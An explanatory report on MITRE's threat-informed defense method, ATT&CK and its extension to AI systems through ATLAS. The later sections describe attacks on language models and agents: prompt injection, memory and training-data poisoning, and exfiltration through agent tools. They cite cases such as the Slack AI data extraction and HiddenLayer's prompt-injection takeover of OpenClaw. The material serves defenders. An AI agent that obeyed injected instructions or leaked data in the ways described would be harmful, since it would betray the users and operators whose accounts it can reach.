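# The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense and its approach to securing AI

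## What the Center is and why it starts from observed attacks

The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) is a non-profit research group that wants organisations to choose their cyber defences based on what attackers have already done. MITRE, the American not-for-profit company that operates it, also runs research centres for the US federal government. Member organisations pay for the Center's projects, and anyone may use the results for free. The Center's work builds on MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems. Since 2024 the Center has also helped extend this method to attacks on AI systems through a sister knowledge base, MITRE ATLAS.

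### Members, money and products

The Center began in November 2019 as the first initiative of MITRE Engenuity, a foundation with its own board and private funding that MITRE had just created to work with industry. MITRE (2019) named 13 founding participants, including Microsoft, Siemens, Bank of America and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The idea for the Center grew out of demand for ATT&CK. In *Updates from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense*, Jon Baker (2025), then the Center's director, recalled meetings with companies that used ATT&CK heavily, wanted more of it sooner and were willing to help. MITRE Engenuity was still announcing the Center's releases in April 2024 (MITRE, 2024), but MITRE now operates the Center itself.

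The Center reached 30 members within two years, by MITRE's count, and had 38 in April 2024. In late July 2026 it had 27 members and 53 published projects, according to the Center's *Our Mission*. Banks are one large group of members, and the Center's *2025 Impact Report* names Bank of America, Citi, JPMorganChase and Lloyds. It also names security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and AttackIQ, and manufacturers such as Siemens and Fujitsu. Besides paying, members propose projects, choose which to sponsor and see results before the public does. The Center also gives them a digital badge to use in their marketing.

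That last benefit matters because some members use ATT&CK to market their products. Under the terms in MITRE ATT&CK's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone may build ATT&CK into a product at no charge so long as they do not imply that MITRE endorses it. CrowdStrike (2025) advertised "100% detection and 100% protection" in ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's trials of security products against re-enacted attacks. AttackIQ's *What Is Threat-Informed Defense?* explains the concept and then promotes the company's testing platform, noting that AttackIQ is a founding partner of the Center. Baker has since joined AttackIQ as a vice-president. In the Center's *2024 Impact Report*, an Intel executive said a Center project on hardware security features was a priority for the company's commercial product launch.

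These interests don't necessarily compromise the research, because anyone can download and check it. Still, much of the published praise for threat-informed defense comes from firms that earn money from it. MITRE has kept formal control of ATT&CK. The advisory council that MITRE (2026) announced in February includes people from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, but it has no governing authority.

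### One attack in ATT&CK's terms

MITRE researchers started ATT&CK in 2013 for an experiment on their own network. One team imitated real intruders inside a heavily monitored part of the network while another tried to catch them, and both teams needed the same list of what intruders do. That list, ATT&CK, still describes an attack from the attacker's side, as a series of goals and ways of reaching them.

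An attack on Ukraine's power supply shows how the vocabulary is used. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened the breakers at more than 50 substations of three distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), a US programme on the security of industrial systems.

The attackers needed a way in. ATT&CK calls an immediate goal like this a *tactic*, and this one is Initial Access. A *technique* is a general way of reaching the goal, in this case Phishing, and a *sub-technique* is a narrower version of it, here Spearphishing Attachment, a targeted email with a malicious file. The *procedure* is what these particular attackers did. According to ATT&CK's entry for the campaign, they emailed Microsoft Office attachments and so got their first foothold in many of the companies' office systems. CyOTE describes phishing, which began as early as May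 2014, only as the likely way in.

Once inside, the attackers had to send orders to the machines they had taken over. This tactic is Command and Control, and the sub-technique is Web Protocols, which means hiding the communication among ordinary web traffic. For the procedure, MITRE ATT&CK's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack (C0028)* records that the BlackEnergy malware contacted its control servers with HTTP POST requests, the kind of message a browser sends when someone submits a form. The industrial half of the same campaign record describes how the attackers also overwrote the built-in software of the converters that linked older equipment to the network. The converters stopped working, and operators found it hard or impossible to communicate with the equipment behind them.

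Another group attacking another company would write different emails and use different malware. Its emails would still fall under Spearphishing Attachment, and a defence aimed at that sub-technique might catch both groups. The Center's method depends on this middle level of description, which is specific enough for a defender to act on and general enough to still apply when attackers use different tools.

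ATT&CK has grown since its public release in May 2015, when it held 96 techniques under 9 tactics, all for Windows networks. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. Its main part, Enterprise, covers office networks and cloud services and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Two smaller parts, for mobile devices and industrial control systems, have 78 techniques each. Across all three, ATT&CK describes 182 attacker groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. The technique counts for 2015 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because MITRE reorganised the list in 2020 and turned many narrow techniques into sub-techniques.

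### What evidence admits a technique

Most entries come from public reports of real intrusions, but MITRE's rule is looser than that. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the knowledge base's own account of its methods, list four kinds of acceptable evidence:

- *Reported*: public sources describe attackers using the behaviour.
- *Reported, non-public*: the evidence of use is private, but public sources show that the technique exists.
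- *Underreported*: attackers are probably using the behaviour, but those who know are unable or unwilling to publish.
- *Unreported*: no source, public or private, shows attackers using it. Security researchers have published the method, and MITRE's staff judge that attackers are likely to take it up.

MITRE includes the last category because attackers often adopt published methods quickly. A technique's presence in ATT&CK therefore does not prove that anyone has used it in a real attack. MITRE records observed use in the procedure examples on the technique's page. For the groups it profiles, MITRE requires a publicly available source for each technique and accepts no leaked or classified material.

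Before giving a behaviour its own entry, the staff look for evidence of it and also ask whether defenders would have to detect or block it differently from what is already on the list. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly secured web form. The attack is very common, but it has no technique of its own because MITRE treats it as one variety of Exploit Public-Facing Application.

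MITRE acknowledges gaps in the record. Strom and colleagues write that most of the incidents defenders discover never become public, and MITRE warns that a campaign's entry in ATT&CK lists only the attackers' techniques that open reporting has revealed.

### From past attacks to higher costs

The Center defines threat-informed defense as the systematic application of "a deep understanding of adversary tradecraft and technology" to improve defences. In practice, defenders learn how attackers behave, choose protections against that behaviour and re-enact it to see whether the protections work. The Center has built scoring and testing tools for each of these steps. Because nobody can defend against every possible scenario, the Center's *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* tells defenders to choose by likelihood, based on "what has happened rather than what could happen". Taken literally, this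 is stricter than ATT&CK's own rule of evidence, which leaves some room for what could happen.

Why should this make anyone safer? The Center's answer is a chain of claims, and each of them rests on an assumption.

The Center's approach begins with the claim that attackers reuse what works. According to the Center, they keep using a method until it stops succeeding, and hold new ones in reserve until defences improve. Protection against last year's common methods is therefore still useful this year, and other banks can learn from an attack on one bank. This reasoning assumes that attacks recur in a recognisable form, across victims and over time.

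The Center also claims that an attacker's methods are harder to change than their tools or network addresses. It takes this from the Pyramid of Pain, a diagram that ranks the things a defender can detect by how much trouble losing them causes the attacker. The security specialist David Bianco published it in a blog post in March 2013. Mandiant, a US security company, had just released a detailed report on a hacking group, and Bianco noticed that defenders were loading the group's domain names into their filters but paying little attention to the data on how its 40 or more tools behaved.

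| What the defender blocks | Example | What the attacker must do next |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The digital fingerprint of one malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP address | The network address of an attacking server | Switch to another address, which some services do automatically |
| Domain name | The web address of a malicious site | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two to spread |
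| Network and host artefacts | An odd browser label in the attacker's web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Tools | A backdoor or a password cracker | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Logging in with stolen credentials | Learn a new way of working |

An attacker who loses methods at the top of the pyramid, across many stages of an attack, can give up or start from scratch, and Bianco thought giving up would look attractive. The follow-up post, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), also considers the defender's effort. Tracking hundreds of short-lived IP addresses takes a defender a lot of work, while the attacker replaces them for little or nothing. Detecting methods takes a lot of resources to set up but fairly few to maintain, and the attacker has to spend more resources each time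 a method stops working. Bianco ranked the levels by reasoning from how attackers operate and did not measure what attackers or defenders spent.

To block a method, defenders must also notice it, which is harder than matching an address against a list. Many techniques use ordinary features of a computer system that staff need for their work. Sundar (2025) points out in *Threat-Informed Defense is a Mindset, Not a Technique* that not every technique in ATT&CK is malicious in itself. The argument for blocking methods holds only if defenders can tell an attacker's use of a feature from an administrator's.

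A single company sees only the attacks that reach it, but if victims and security firms pool their reports, every defender can prepare for methods that only a few have met. This is what the Center means when it writes that threat-informed defense makes defenders' collective resources greater than those of any one adversary. The Center gives the results away so that a company that cannot afford its own intelligence team can still use the shared list. Pooling assumes that people who notice attacks are willing to report them, in enough detail for others to use and without leaving out whole classes of attack.

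If defenders block the common methods, attackers must find new vulnerabilities, build new tools and look for other ways in. They often have to restart the attack, which gives defenders another chance to notice them. The Center argues that, over time, the added work and expense deter some attacks. In MITRE's 2024 announcement, Baker described the aim as "shifting the economics of cyber-attacks in favor of the defenders". This can work only if attackers care about the added work and expense, and if new methods remain slow and expensive to develop.

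The whole chain rests on the expectation that the future will resemble the past. In *Getting Started with Threat-Informed Defense*, the Center says it hopes eventually to use a long record of attackers' habits to anticipate how they will change. Even that forecast would be extrapolated from attacks that had been observed and recorded.

### Checklists and patches

A more familiar way to decide what to protect is to work through a compliance framework, such as the PCI rules for companies that handle payment cards. Such a framework sets out a broad range of controls that an auditor can verify, and it requires much the same of every organisation it covers, whoever is attacking them. The Center regards these frameworks as the foundation an organisation should have in place before it uses knowledge of attackers to decide where to put effort beyond the minimum. Strom and colleagues warn against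 using ATT&CK as another checklist, with a box to tick for every technique. They consider full coverage unrealistic, and would rather see defenders repeatedly gather intelligence, build defences and test them.

The other is to patch every known software flaw. Large organisations have more flaws than they can fix at once, so the Center advises starting with those that a relevant attacker is most likely to exploit. It recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates that probability from records of real exploitation. A flaw rated severe can wait if nobody exploits it. Patching also doesn't address many of the techniques in ATT&CK, because they don't require a flaw. For example, an intruder who signs in with a stolen password is using the technique Valid Accounts, and the software is working as intended.

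## How observed attacks become defensive priorities, and how well this works

The Center turns a record of attacks into a defence plan in five steps. Defenders count how often attackers use each technique, rank the techniques, look up safeguards against those near the top, test the safeguards by re-enacting attacks, and then review the whole programme. Mistakes carry over between steps, so a technique that nobody counts at the start is unlikely to get a safeguard.

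### Counting sightings

A sighting is one recorded observation of an attack technique in use. A security product raises an alert, or an analyst investigates an intrusion, and someone labels the behaviour with an ATT&CK technique. The Center's Sightings Ecosystem project pools these records from contributing organisations and counts how often each technique appears. *Defenses in Summary*, part of the project's reporting, concentrates on the 15 techniques that contributors observed most.

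Contributors can record only what their sensors detect, and sensors detect some parts of an attack much better than others. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the detection rules of three commercial products that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. Of the 19 techniques under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, 18 had a rule in at least one product. Of the 10 under Reconnaissance, the tactic of gathering information about a victim, 4 did. An attacker who reads employees' social media profiles, for example, leaves no trace on the employer's machines.

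Counts from products like these will show plenty of persistence and little reconnaissance, however much time attackers spend on each. A low count can mean that attackers rarely use a technique or that defenders rarely notice it. The number of rules for a technique may also skew its count. One of the three products, Carbon Black, had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a trusted Windows program. In each product, between 10% and 13% of the techniques had just one rule. Unless contributors group their alerts by incident, one piece of malware that sets off alerts on a thousand machines can count for more than a careful intrusion that does far more damage.

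### Ranking techniques

The Center's Top ATT&CK Techniques project scores each technique on three qualities, because a ranking by frequency alone would prioritize some techniques that attackers can easily do without. *Prevalence* is how often attackers use the technique. *Choke point* is the extent to which many different attacks depend on it, so that blocking it would disrupt them all. *Actionability* is how much defenders can do about it with existing detections and controls.

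The weight given to each quality is a matter of judgement and can decide the result. Suppose a defender scores three techniques from 0 to 10 on each quality and adds up the scores, using the invented numbers below. In the Scheduled Task technique, the attacker sets the computer to run a malicious program at a chosen time.

| Technique | Prevalence | Choke point | Actionability | Total, equal weights | Total, prevalence counted twice |
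|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Task | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| Valid Accounts | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 23 |
| Phishing | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 24 |

With equal weights, Scheduled Task ranks first and Phishing last. If the defender doubles the weight on prevalence, the order reverses, even though nothing about the attackers has changed. More attack data would make the prevalence scores more accurate, but the defender would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

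Because the ranking accounts for actionability, a technique ranks lower when defenders have no good way to counter it. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to buy this year, but readers can easily misread a low rank as a sign that the technique is harmless.

The Center planned to renew the project in 2026. Its research plan for the year, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026), promised a fully documented scoring model rather than a fixed list, so that organisations could adapt the ranking to their own threats. The model would base prevalence on security vendors' public threat reports, and actionability on the detection advice introduced in ATT&CK version 18 and the Center's own catalogue of safeguards. Vendors' reports would be biased differently from sensor data, because vendors choose which attacks to write about. The Center's blog had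 not announced the renewal by 4 December 2026.

### Recording the order of an attack

A ranked list shows techniques separately, but attackers use them in combination. To capture these combinations, the Center developed Attack Flow, a language and drawing tool for recording how one action led to another.

A recent exercise shows what a list leaves out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a red team, a group of testers who imitate attackers, break into two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the route into one of them, a government services body:

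1. The team logged in to a web application that still had its default passwords.
2. From there it could send email from an internal address, and phishing messages from that trusted sender got it onto four workstations.
3. It ran a tool that maps the accounts and permissions on a Windows network.
4. It registered a new computer account, which the network allowed any ordinary user to do.
5. A badly configured certificate service then let it obtain certificates in the names of privileged users, and with these it took over the whole network.

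A list of techniques would include phishing and the misuse of certificates but would not show that the phishing worked because of the default passwords. Defenders who can see the sequence can look for the easiest place to break it. They can also compare the flows of many attacks to find choke points, the steps that keep recurring. In Sundar's plan, a security architect at HCA Healthcare, one of the Center's members, praises Attack Flow for this use.

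A flow can only be as complete as the incident report it is based on. To help fill the gaps, the Center planned to add its Technique Inference Engine, a machine-learning model trained on threat reports. An analyst enters the techniques known from an incident, and the model suggests others that probably occurred. Investigators can then look for evidence of them. If analysts recorded these suggestions as sightings, patterns already common in old reports would appear even more common.

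### Choosing and testing safeguards

The next step is to list defenses that might stop each top-ranked technique. The Center publishes these lists in Mappings Explorer, a free website that links ATT&CK techniques to security products and standard sets of controls, including NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The Center found that the NIST controls relevant to the 15 most observed techniques came mainly from three families: access control, system and information integrity, and configuration management. In January 2026 the Center added a widely used set of cloud security controls, and later that year it mapped the CIS Controls, a popular set of basic safeguards.

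For organisations that already have to follow one of these standards, the mappings show which of their existing controls address the attacks they worry about most. But the mappings go out of date quickly, because ATT&CK has two major releases a year and vendors change their products constantly. Sundar's plan for 2026 was to bring them up to version 18, and by mid-October ATT&CK had reached version 20. The Center is developing an AI-assisted process to keep the mappings current. Even a current mapping shows only that a control can help against a technique, and how much it helps depends on how an organisation has set it up.

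Emulation, the safe re-enactment of known attack procedures, is meant to check whether defenses work. Defenders can use the Center's Adversary Emulation Library, MITRE's Caldera platform or Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests from the security company Red Canary. The Center recommends repeating the tests regularly.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a defender can detect a technique in general, because most techniques can be carried out in several ways. *Part 13* (2024) of a series on building detections by the security company SpecterOps uses the example of session enumeration, in which an attacker finds out who is logged on to which machines. Different tools do this by different routes through the operating system, so a rule that catches one tool may miss another.

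The last step is to assess the organisation itself with INFORM, a web questionnaire that the Center published in 2026 to succeed a 2024 model. It assesses how far knowledge of attackers shapes an organisation's intelligence work, defences and testing. The Center defines levels for each component, from least to most threat-informed. The tool weights some decisions more heavily than others and recommends improvements by comparing their defensive value with the effort they need. Managers can repeat the assessment to track their progress, but it measures how closely the organisation follows the Center's method. An organisation could score well and still lose its data if the method were less effective than the Center believes.

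### What coverage measures

People who use ATT&CK to judge their defences usually ask about coverage, the share of techniques for which they have a detection or safeguard. Teams often show coverage as a heatmap, a chart of ATT&CK's techniques with the covered ones in green. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate their security products. They also found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertising.

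To test how meaningful the number is, the researchers copied four sets of detection rules in October 2022. Three came from the commercial products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. The fourth was Sigma, a public collection that anyone can contribute to. ATT&CK then listed 191 techniques for office networks, and the researchers counted how many appeared as a label on at least one rule.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage |
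|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

A busy security team would probably ignore many of these rules. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the possible damage with the likelihood that an alert means a real attack. When the researchers kept only the high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic.

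Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Virkud and colleagues read ATT&CK's descriptions of all 53 to work out why. For 21, the available detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others took place on equipment that such products don't monitor, or on outside websites. A vendor could write rules for some of these anyway and advertise that it covers a higher percentage of techniques, but its customers would mostly get more false alarms.

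The products also disagreed about which techniques they were detecting. The researchers found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that rules in at least two of the commercial products named. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared any technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some disagreement is expected, since a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found near-identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both look for suspicious use of `nslookup`, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic files the behaviour under Command and Control, and Splunk files it under Exfiltration, the theft of data. An analyst's conclusions about what the attacker wanted would therefore depend on which product the company had bought.

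MITRE staff who saw the results were not surprised, and one argued that the variety of labels might even be a good thing. That is plausible for describing an incident, because both labels for the `nslookup` rule are defensible. The variety is a more serious problem for anyone who counts the labels, since two products equally able to detect an attack can end up with different coverage figures. It also affects the sightings at the start of the process, where the same behaviour may count towards one technique or another depending on who reported it.

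The Center itself now makes much of this criticism. In September, Feffer (2026) argued in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can show the same green square on a heatmap but have very different defences. Feffer, who leads the Center's work on detection, proposes counting *implementations*, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. An attacker can create a scheduled task with PowerShell, with the command-line program `schtasks.exe` or by editing the Windows Registry directly, and each leaves different traces. If the Center knows of eight implementations and a defender's rules detect two, the defender has 2/8 coverage, even though the heatmap would show the technique as green.

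Feffer adds two measures of quality. One is *robustness*, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering a rule. It comes from Summiting the Pyramid, a Center project that turns Bianco's Pyramid of Pain into a scoring system for individual rules. *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) has five levels. Level 1 rules depend on something the attacker can change at will, such as a file name. Level 2 rules detect a tool the attacker brings, and level 3 rules detect a tool already on the machine. Level 4 rules detect behaviour that some implementations of the technique cannot avoid, and level 5 rules detect behaviour essential to the technique itself.

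*Precision* is how well a rule separates attacks from ordinary work, and it often conflicts with robustness. Nearly every attack starts new programs on a computer, so a rule that reports every new program would be hard to evade, but it would be useless because staff start programs all day. The Center has a separate project on techniques that look harmless in isolation. It ranks sources of log data by six qualities, including how much noise they produce and how much they reveal about intent, to help teams that cannot collect everything decide what to collect first. The Center reports that seven member organisations tested and validated the scoring.

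The Center has combined these measures in a free program, the Detection Coverage Calculator, and has published two case studies on Windows detections. The first examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs, and the Center concluded that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. The follow-up used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that works largely with tools already present on its victims' systems. Coverage of the group's techniques was high, but the detections missed some implementations of those techniques and had weaknesses in robustness and precision.

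Implementation coverage is a clear improvement, but like the rest of the method, it accounts only for what is already documented. The Center built its catalogue of implementations by having a language model break down the examples in ATT&CK and the tests in Atomic Red Team. A defender who scores 8/8 can detect every implementation in those two sources, but an attacker may find a ninth. The fraction also gives rare and common implementations the same weight.

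Rules also stop working, and alerts are no use if nobody acts on them. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports research that found 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing. CISA's two break-ins show how much depends on the people who receive the alerts. At one organisation, staff caught the first malicious file and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. Despite the first organisation's quick response, the red team gained control of the Windows network at both, as The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) also reports. Two organisations are too few for a general conclusion, but a coverage percentage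 would not reflect either outcome.

### Better priorities and fewer breaches

The method can still help set priorities, even though coverage is a poor measure of protection. The Center's data can produce quite specific advice. When the Center compared the 15 most observed techniques with MITRE's public library of detection rules, one rule, which looks for a rapid series of suspicious commands, detected 6 of the 15. Another detected 3. A small team could reasonably install these two rules first. Defenders can also inspect the ranking behind this advice and change its weights if they disagree. Neither the Center's accounts of the method nor Virkud and colleagues' study tests whether teams that follow the ranking stop more attacks than teams that use a checklist or their own judgement.

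The Center's published accounts of its own results contain no good evidence that adopters suffer fewer or less costly breaches, which is the claim that would matter most to a company paying for this work. The Center describes the impact of its first five years in terms of more than 750 researchers, 46 organisations and 40 open-source projects. These figures show that people find the work worth contributing to. Virkud and colleagues studied detection rules, not breaches. They spoke to staff at a leading company that assesses cyber risk, who valued ATT&CK for explaining incidents but not for predicting them. Some of the company's customers took 90% coverage to mean that they were "90% secure".

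Measuring the method's effect on breaches would be hard. The organisations that adopt it most thoroughly include large banks and security companies, which have more money to spend on defence than most and attract more capable attackers. If they suffered fewer breaches than other firms, their spending might be the reason. Better detection could make an adopter look worse at first, because the organisation would find intrusions it used to miss. A fair test would have to follow similar organisations, some using the method and some not, over several years and count losses the same way for all of them.

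## How the method was carried over to AI systems

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, working with IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and others, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart laid out like ATT&CK that covers attacks on machine learning systems. Microsoft had asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning, and 25 said they lacked the right tools. The chart introduced security analysts to these attacks in a format they already used.

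MITRE then developed the chart into a knowledge base, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), and opened its website in June 2021. MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021), list 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK.

The Center joined this work in June 2024, when it started a project called Secure AI. ATLAS remains a MITRE knowledge base, and the Center organises its members' money, staff and data to extend it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 contributors to the project's second phase, including five banks, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. That phase ended with the April 2026 update of ATLAS, and the Center has made Secure AI a continuing effort.

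### What ATLAS kept and what it added

ATLAS uses ATT&CK's basic structure of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, with mitigations linked to the techniques they counter. Its case studies serve much the same purpose as ATT&CK's campaign records. Each case study divides an incident into steps and labels the steps with techniques. ATLAS's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* reproduces, describes ATLAS's techniques as complementary to ATT&CK's.

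Defenders need both lists because an attacker usually has to get through ordinary computers to reach a model. However, the lists are only partly cross-referenced. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), a study of attacks on health organisations, examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that ATLAS explicitly cross-referenced 33 of them. For the rest, the researchers had to choose the best-fitting ATLAS tactic themselves.

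Two of the original tactics had no counterpart in ATT&CK. *AI Model Access* covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from opening a customer account to obtaining the model's files. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparations aimed at the model itself, such as building a copy to practise on. Most of the additions, however, are techniques, and they follow the parts of an AI system that ordinary software doesn't have:

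| Part of the system | ATLAS technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Evade AI Model | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it |
| Training data | Poison Training Data | Plants misleading examples for the model to learn from |
| Retrieval | RAG Credential Harvesting | Uses the model to find passwords in the documents it can look up |
| Agent's memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Plants text that will influence the agent in later sessions |
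| Agent's settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes how the agent behaves from then on |
| Agent's tools | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes the agent send out private data with a tool it may use, such as email |

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up relevant documents and adds them to a model's input. An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools with little human direction.

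The last four rows come from a September 2025 update, which added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, most of them about agents. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. According to its notes for the update, MITRE developed the new agent techniques with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity knows these attacks well, but it also gains when buyers see them in a respected catalogue. The attacks may be real, but the evidence for each one is worth checking.

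ATT&CK itself now includes some of the same attacks as ATLAS. Version 20, released in October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or operator. Security teams that use ATT&CK but not ATLAS will therefore still find at least this attack, the best-known one on language models.

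### How fast the catalogue has grown

ATLAS grew slowly at first and then very quickly. The November 2025 figures below come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites ATLAS's changelog. The other figures come from MITRE's release notes, including *October 2021* (2021).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
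| June 2021 (v2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| October 2021 (v2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 15 |
| September 2025 (v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (v5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and another 18 in the two months after September 2025. The totals have risen since then. A case study that MITRE created in February 2026 is numbered 51, which probably makes it the 52nd because the numbering starts at zero. Cunningham and Dotter credit the second phase of Secure AI with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also began updating ATLAS every month during that phase.

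These figures measure how fast people write entries, which can be quite different from how fast attacks increase. For example, ATLAS dates an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, to 20 August 2024, but MITRE created the case study on 7 November 2025, more than 14 months later. A plot of case studies by entry date would show a burst of attacks in late 2025 that partly reflects MITRE adding older incidents.

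### Attacks that nobody has suffered

ATLAS differs most from ATT&CK in the evidence it accepts. ATT&CK includes some techniques without a known victim, but ATLAS relies on them much more. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* describes ATLAS as based on observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by security groups and AI red teams. ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in academic research.

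MITRE had a practical reason to be lenient about evidence, since companies were connecting models to their data before many attacks had been recorded. But this leniency doesn't fit well with the Center's advice to plan around past attacks, because much of ATLAS describes attacks that could happen.

Since September 2025 ATLAS has dealt with this by labelling each technique with its *maturity*, meaning the level of evidence behind its use. There are three levels:

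- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A paper in which researchers corrupt the training data of a model they built themselves would be enough.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. The Slack AI case is evidence of this kind. The security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data from private channels.
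- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system. In one of ATLAS's earliest case studies, two people in China deceived the facial recognition that protected a government tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million.

ATLAS's website now lets users filter techniques by these levels. A defender who selects only realized techniques gets the list closest to the Center's original method, but it leaves out attacks that already work and that criminals may soon adopt. Neither MITRE's notes on the labels nor Cunningham and Dotter's account of the filter gives the number of techniques at each level.

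The labels also don't show how often a technique is used. ATLAS labels a technique as realized whether it appeared in a single real incident or criminals use it every day. ATLAS therefore offers nothing like the sightings that the Center counts for ATT&CK, and anyone ranking attacks on AI systems by prevalence would have to start from other data.

### The search for real incidents

MITRE and the Center tried to collect that data directly. In October 2024 they launched AI Incident Sharing, a web form where anyone can report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one. MITRE promised to protect and anonymise the reports before sharing them with a community of collaborators. Organisations that submit an incident can be considered for membership. MITRE already had experience of persuading competitors to share embarrassing information, because it ran a similar exchange for aviation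 safety data.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project page, *Secure AI*, asks for contributors who will share "incident metrics and insights" but does not give the number of incidents reported. Cunningham and Dotter do not give it either, although they count the project's new techniques and case studies. Even if the exchange succeeded, outsiders would learn little from it, because the anonymised reports go only to participants.

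Victims' own records may be part of the problem. An organisation that logs network traffic but not what its chatbot read and did would struggle to recognise a prompt injection afterwards, let alone report one.

Public evidence of prompt injection has nonetheless grown. *SoK*, a survey of such attacks by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. It also cites Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure measures how often an injection worked. An injection can do harm only if a susceptible system reads it and that system has something worth stealing or the power to do damage.

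The survey also describes working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. These exploits prove that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited the flaws before researchers found them.

Evidence of real attacks is clearer for the ordinary software around AI models. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 CISA added seven flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. One was in LiteLLM, a program that passes applications' requests to different AI models. Attackers can use such a flaw to expose an AI system without deceiving any model, and defenders can respond with the tools they already have, starting with a patch.

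### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE had a chance to apply the method to recent incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts and messages. Anyone who controls the agent can also reach those accounts and messages.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the ATLAS team mapped the incidents to tactics, techniques and procedures, drew the attack flow and used it to identify choke points. The Center's Secure AI project lead and members of its research team contributed to the work.

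The incidents were quite different. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned online guide that counts seven new techniques in the investigation, mentions control interfaces that users had left exposed and a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. Because of the flaw, a user who followed a malicious link could give away the access token to their own agent. In a third case, dated 3 February, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer used prompt injection to bring OpenClaw under an attacker's remote control as a demonstration. Damianakis and Psounis cite ATLAS's record of this case, which lists HiddenLayer as the actor.

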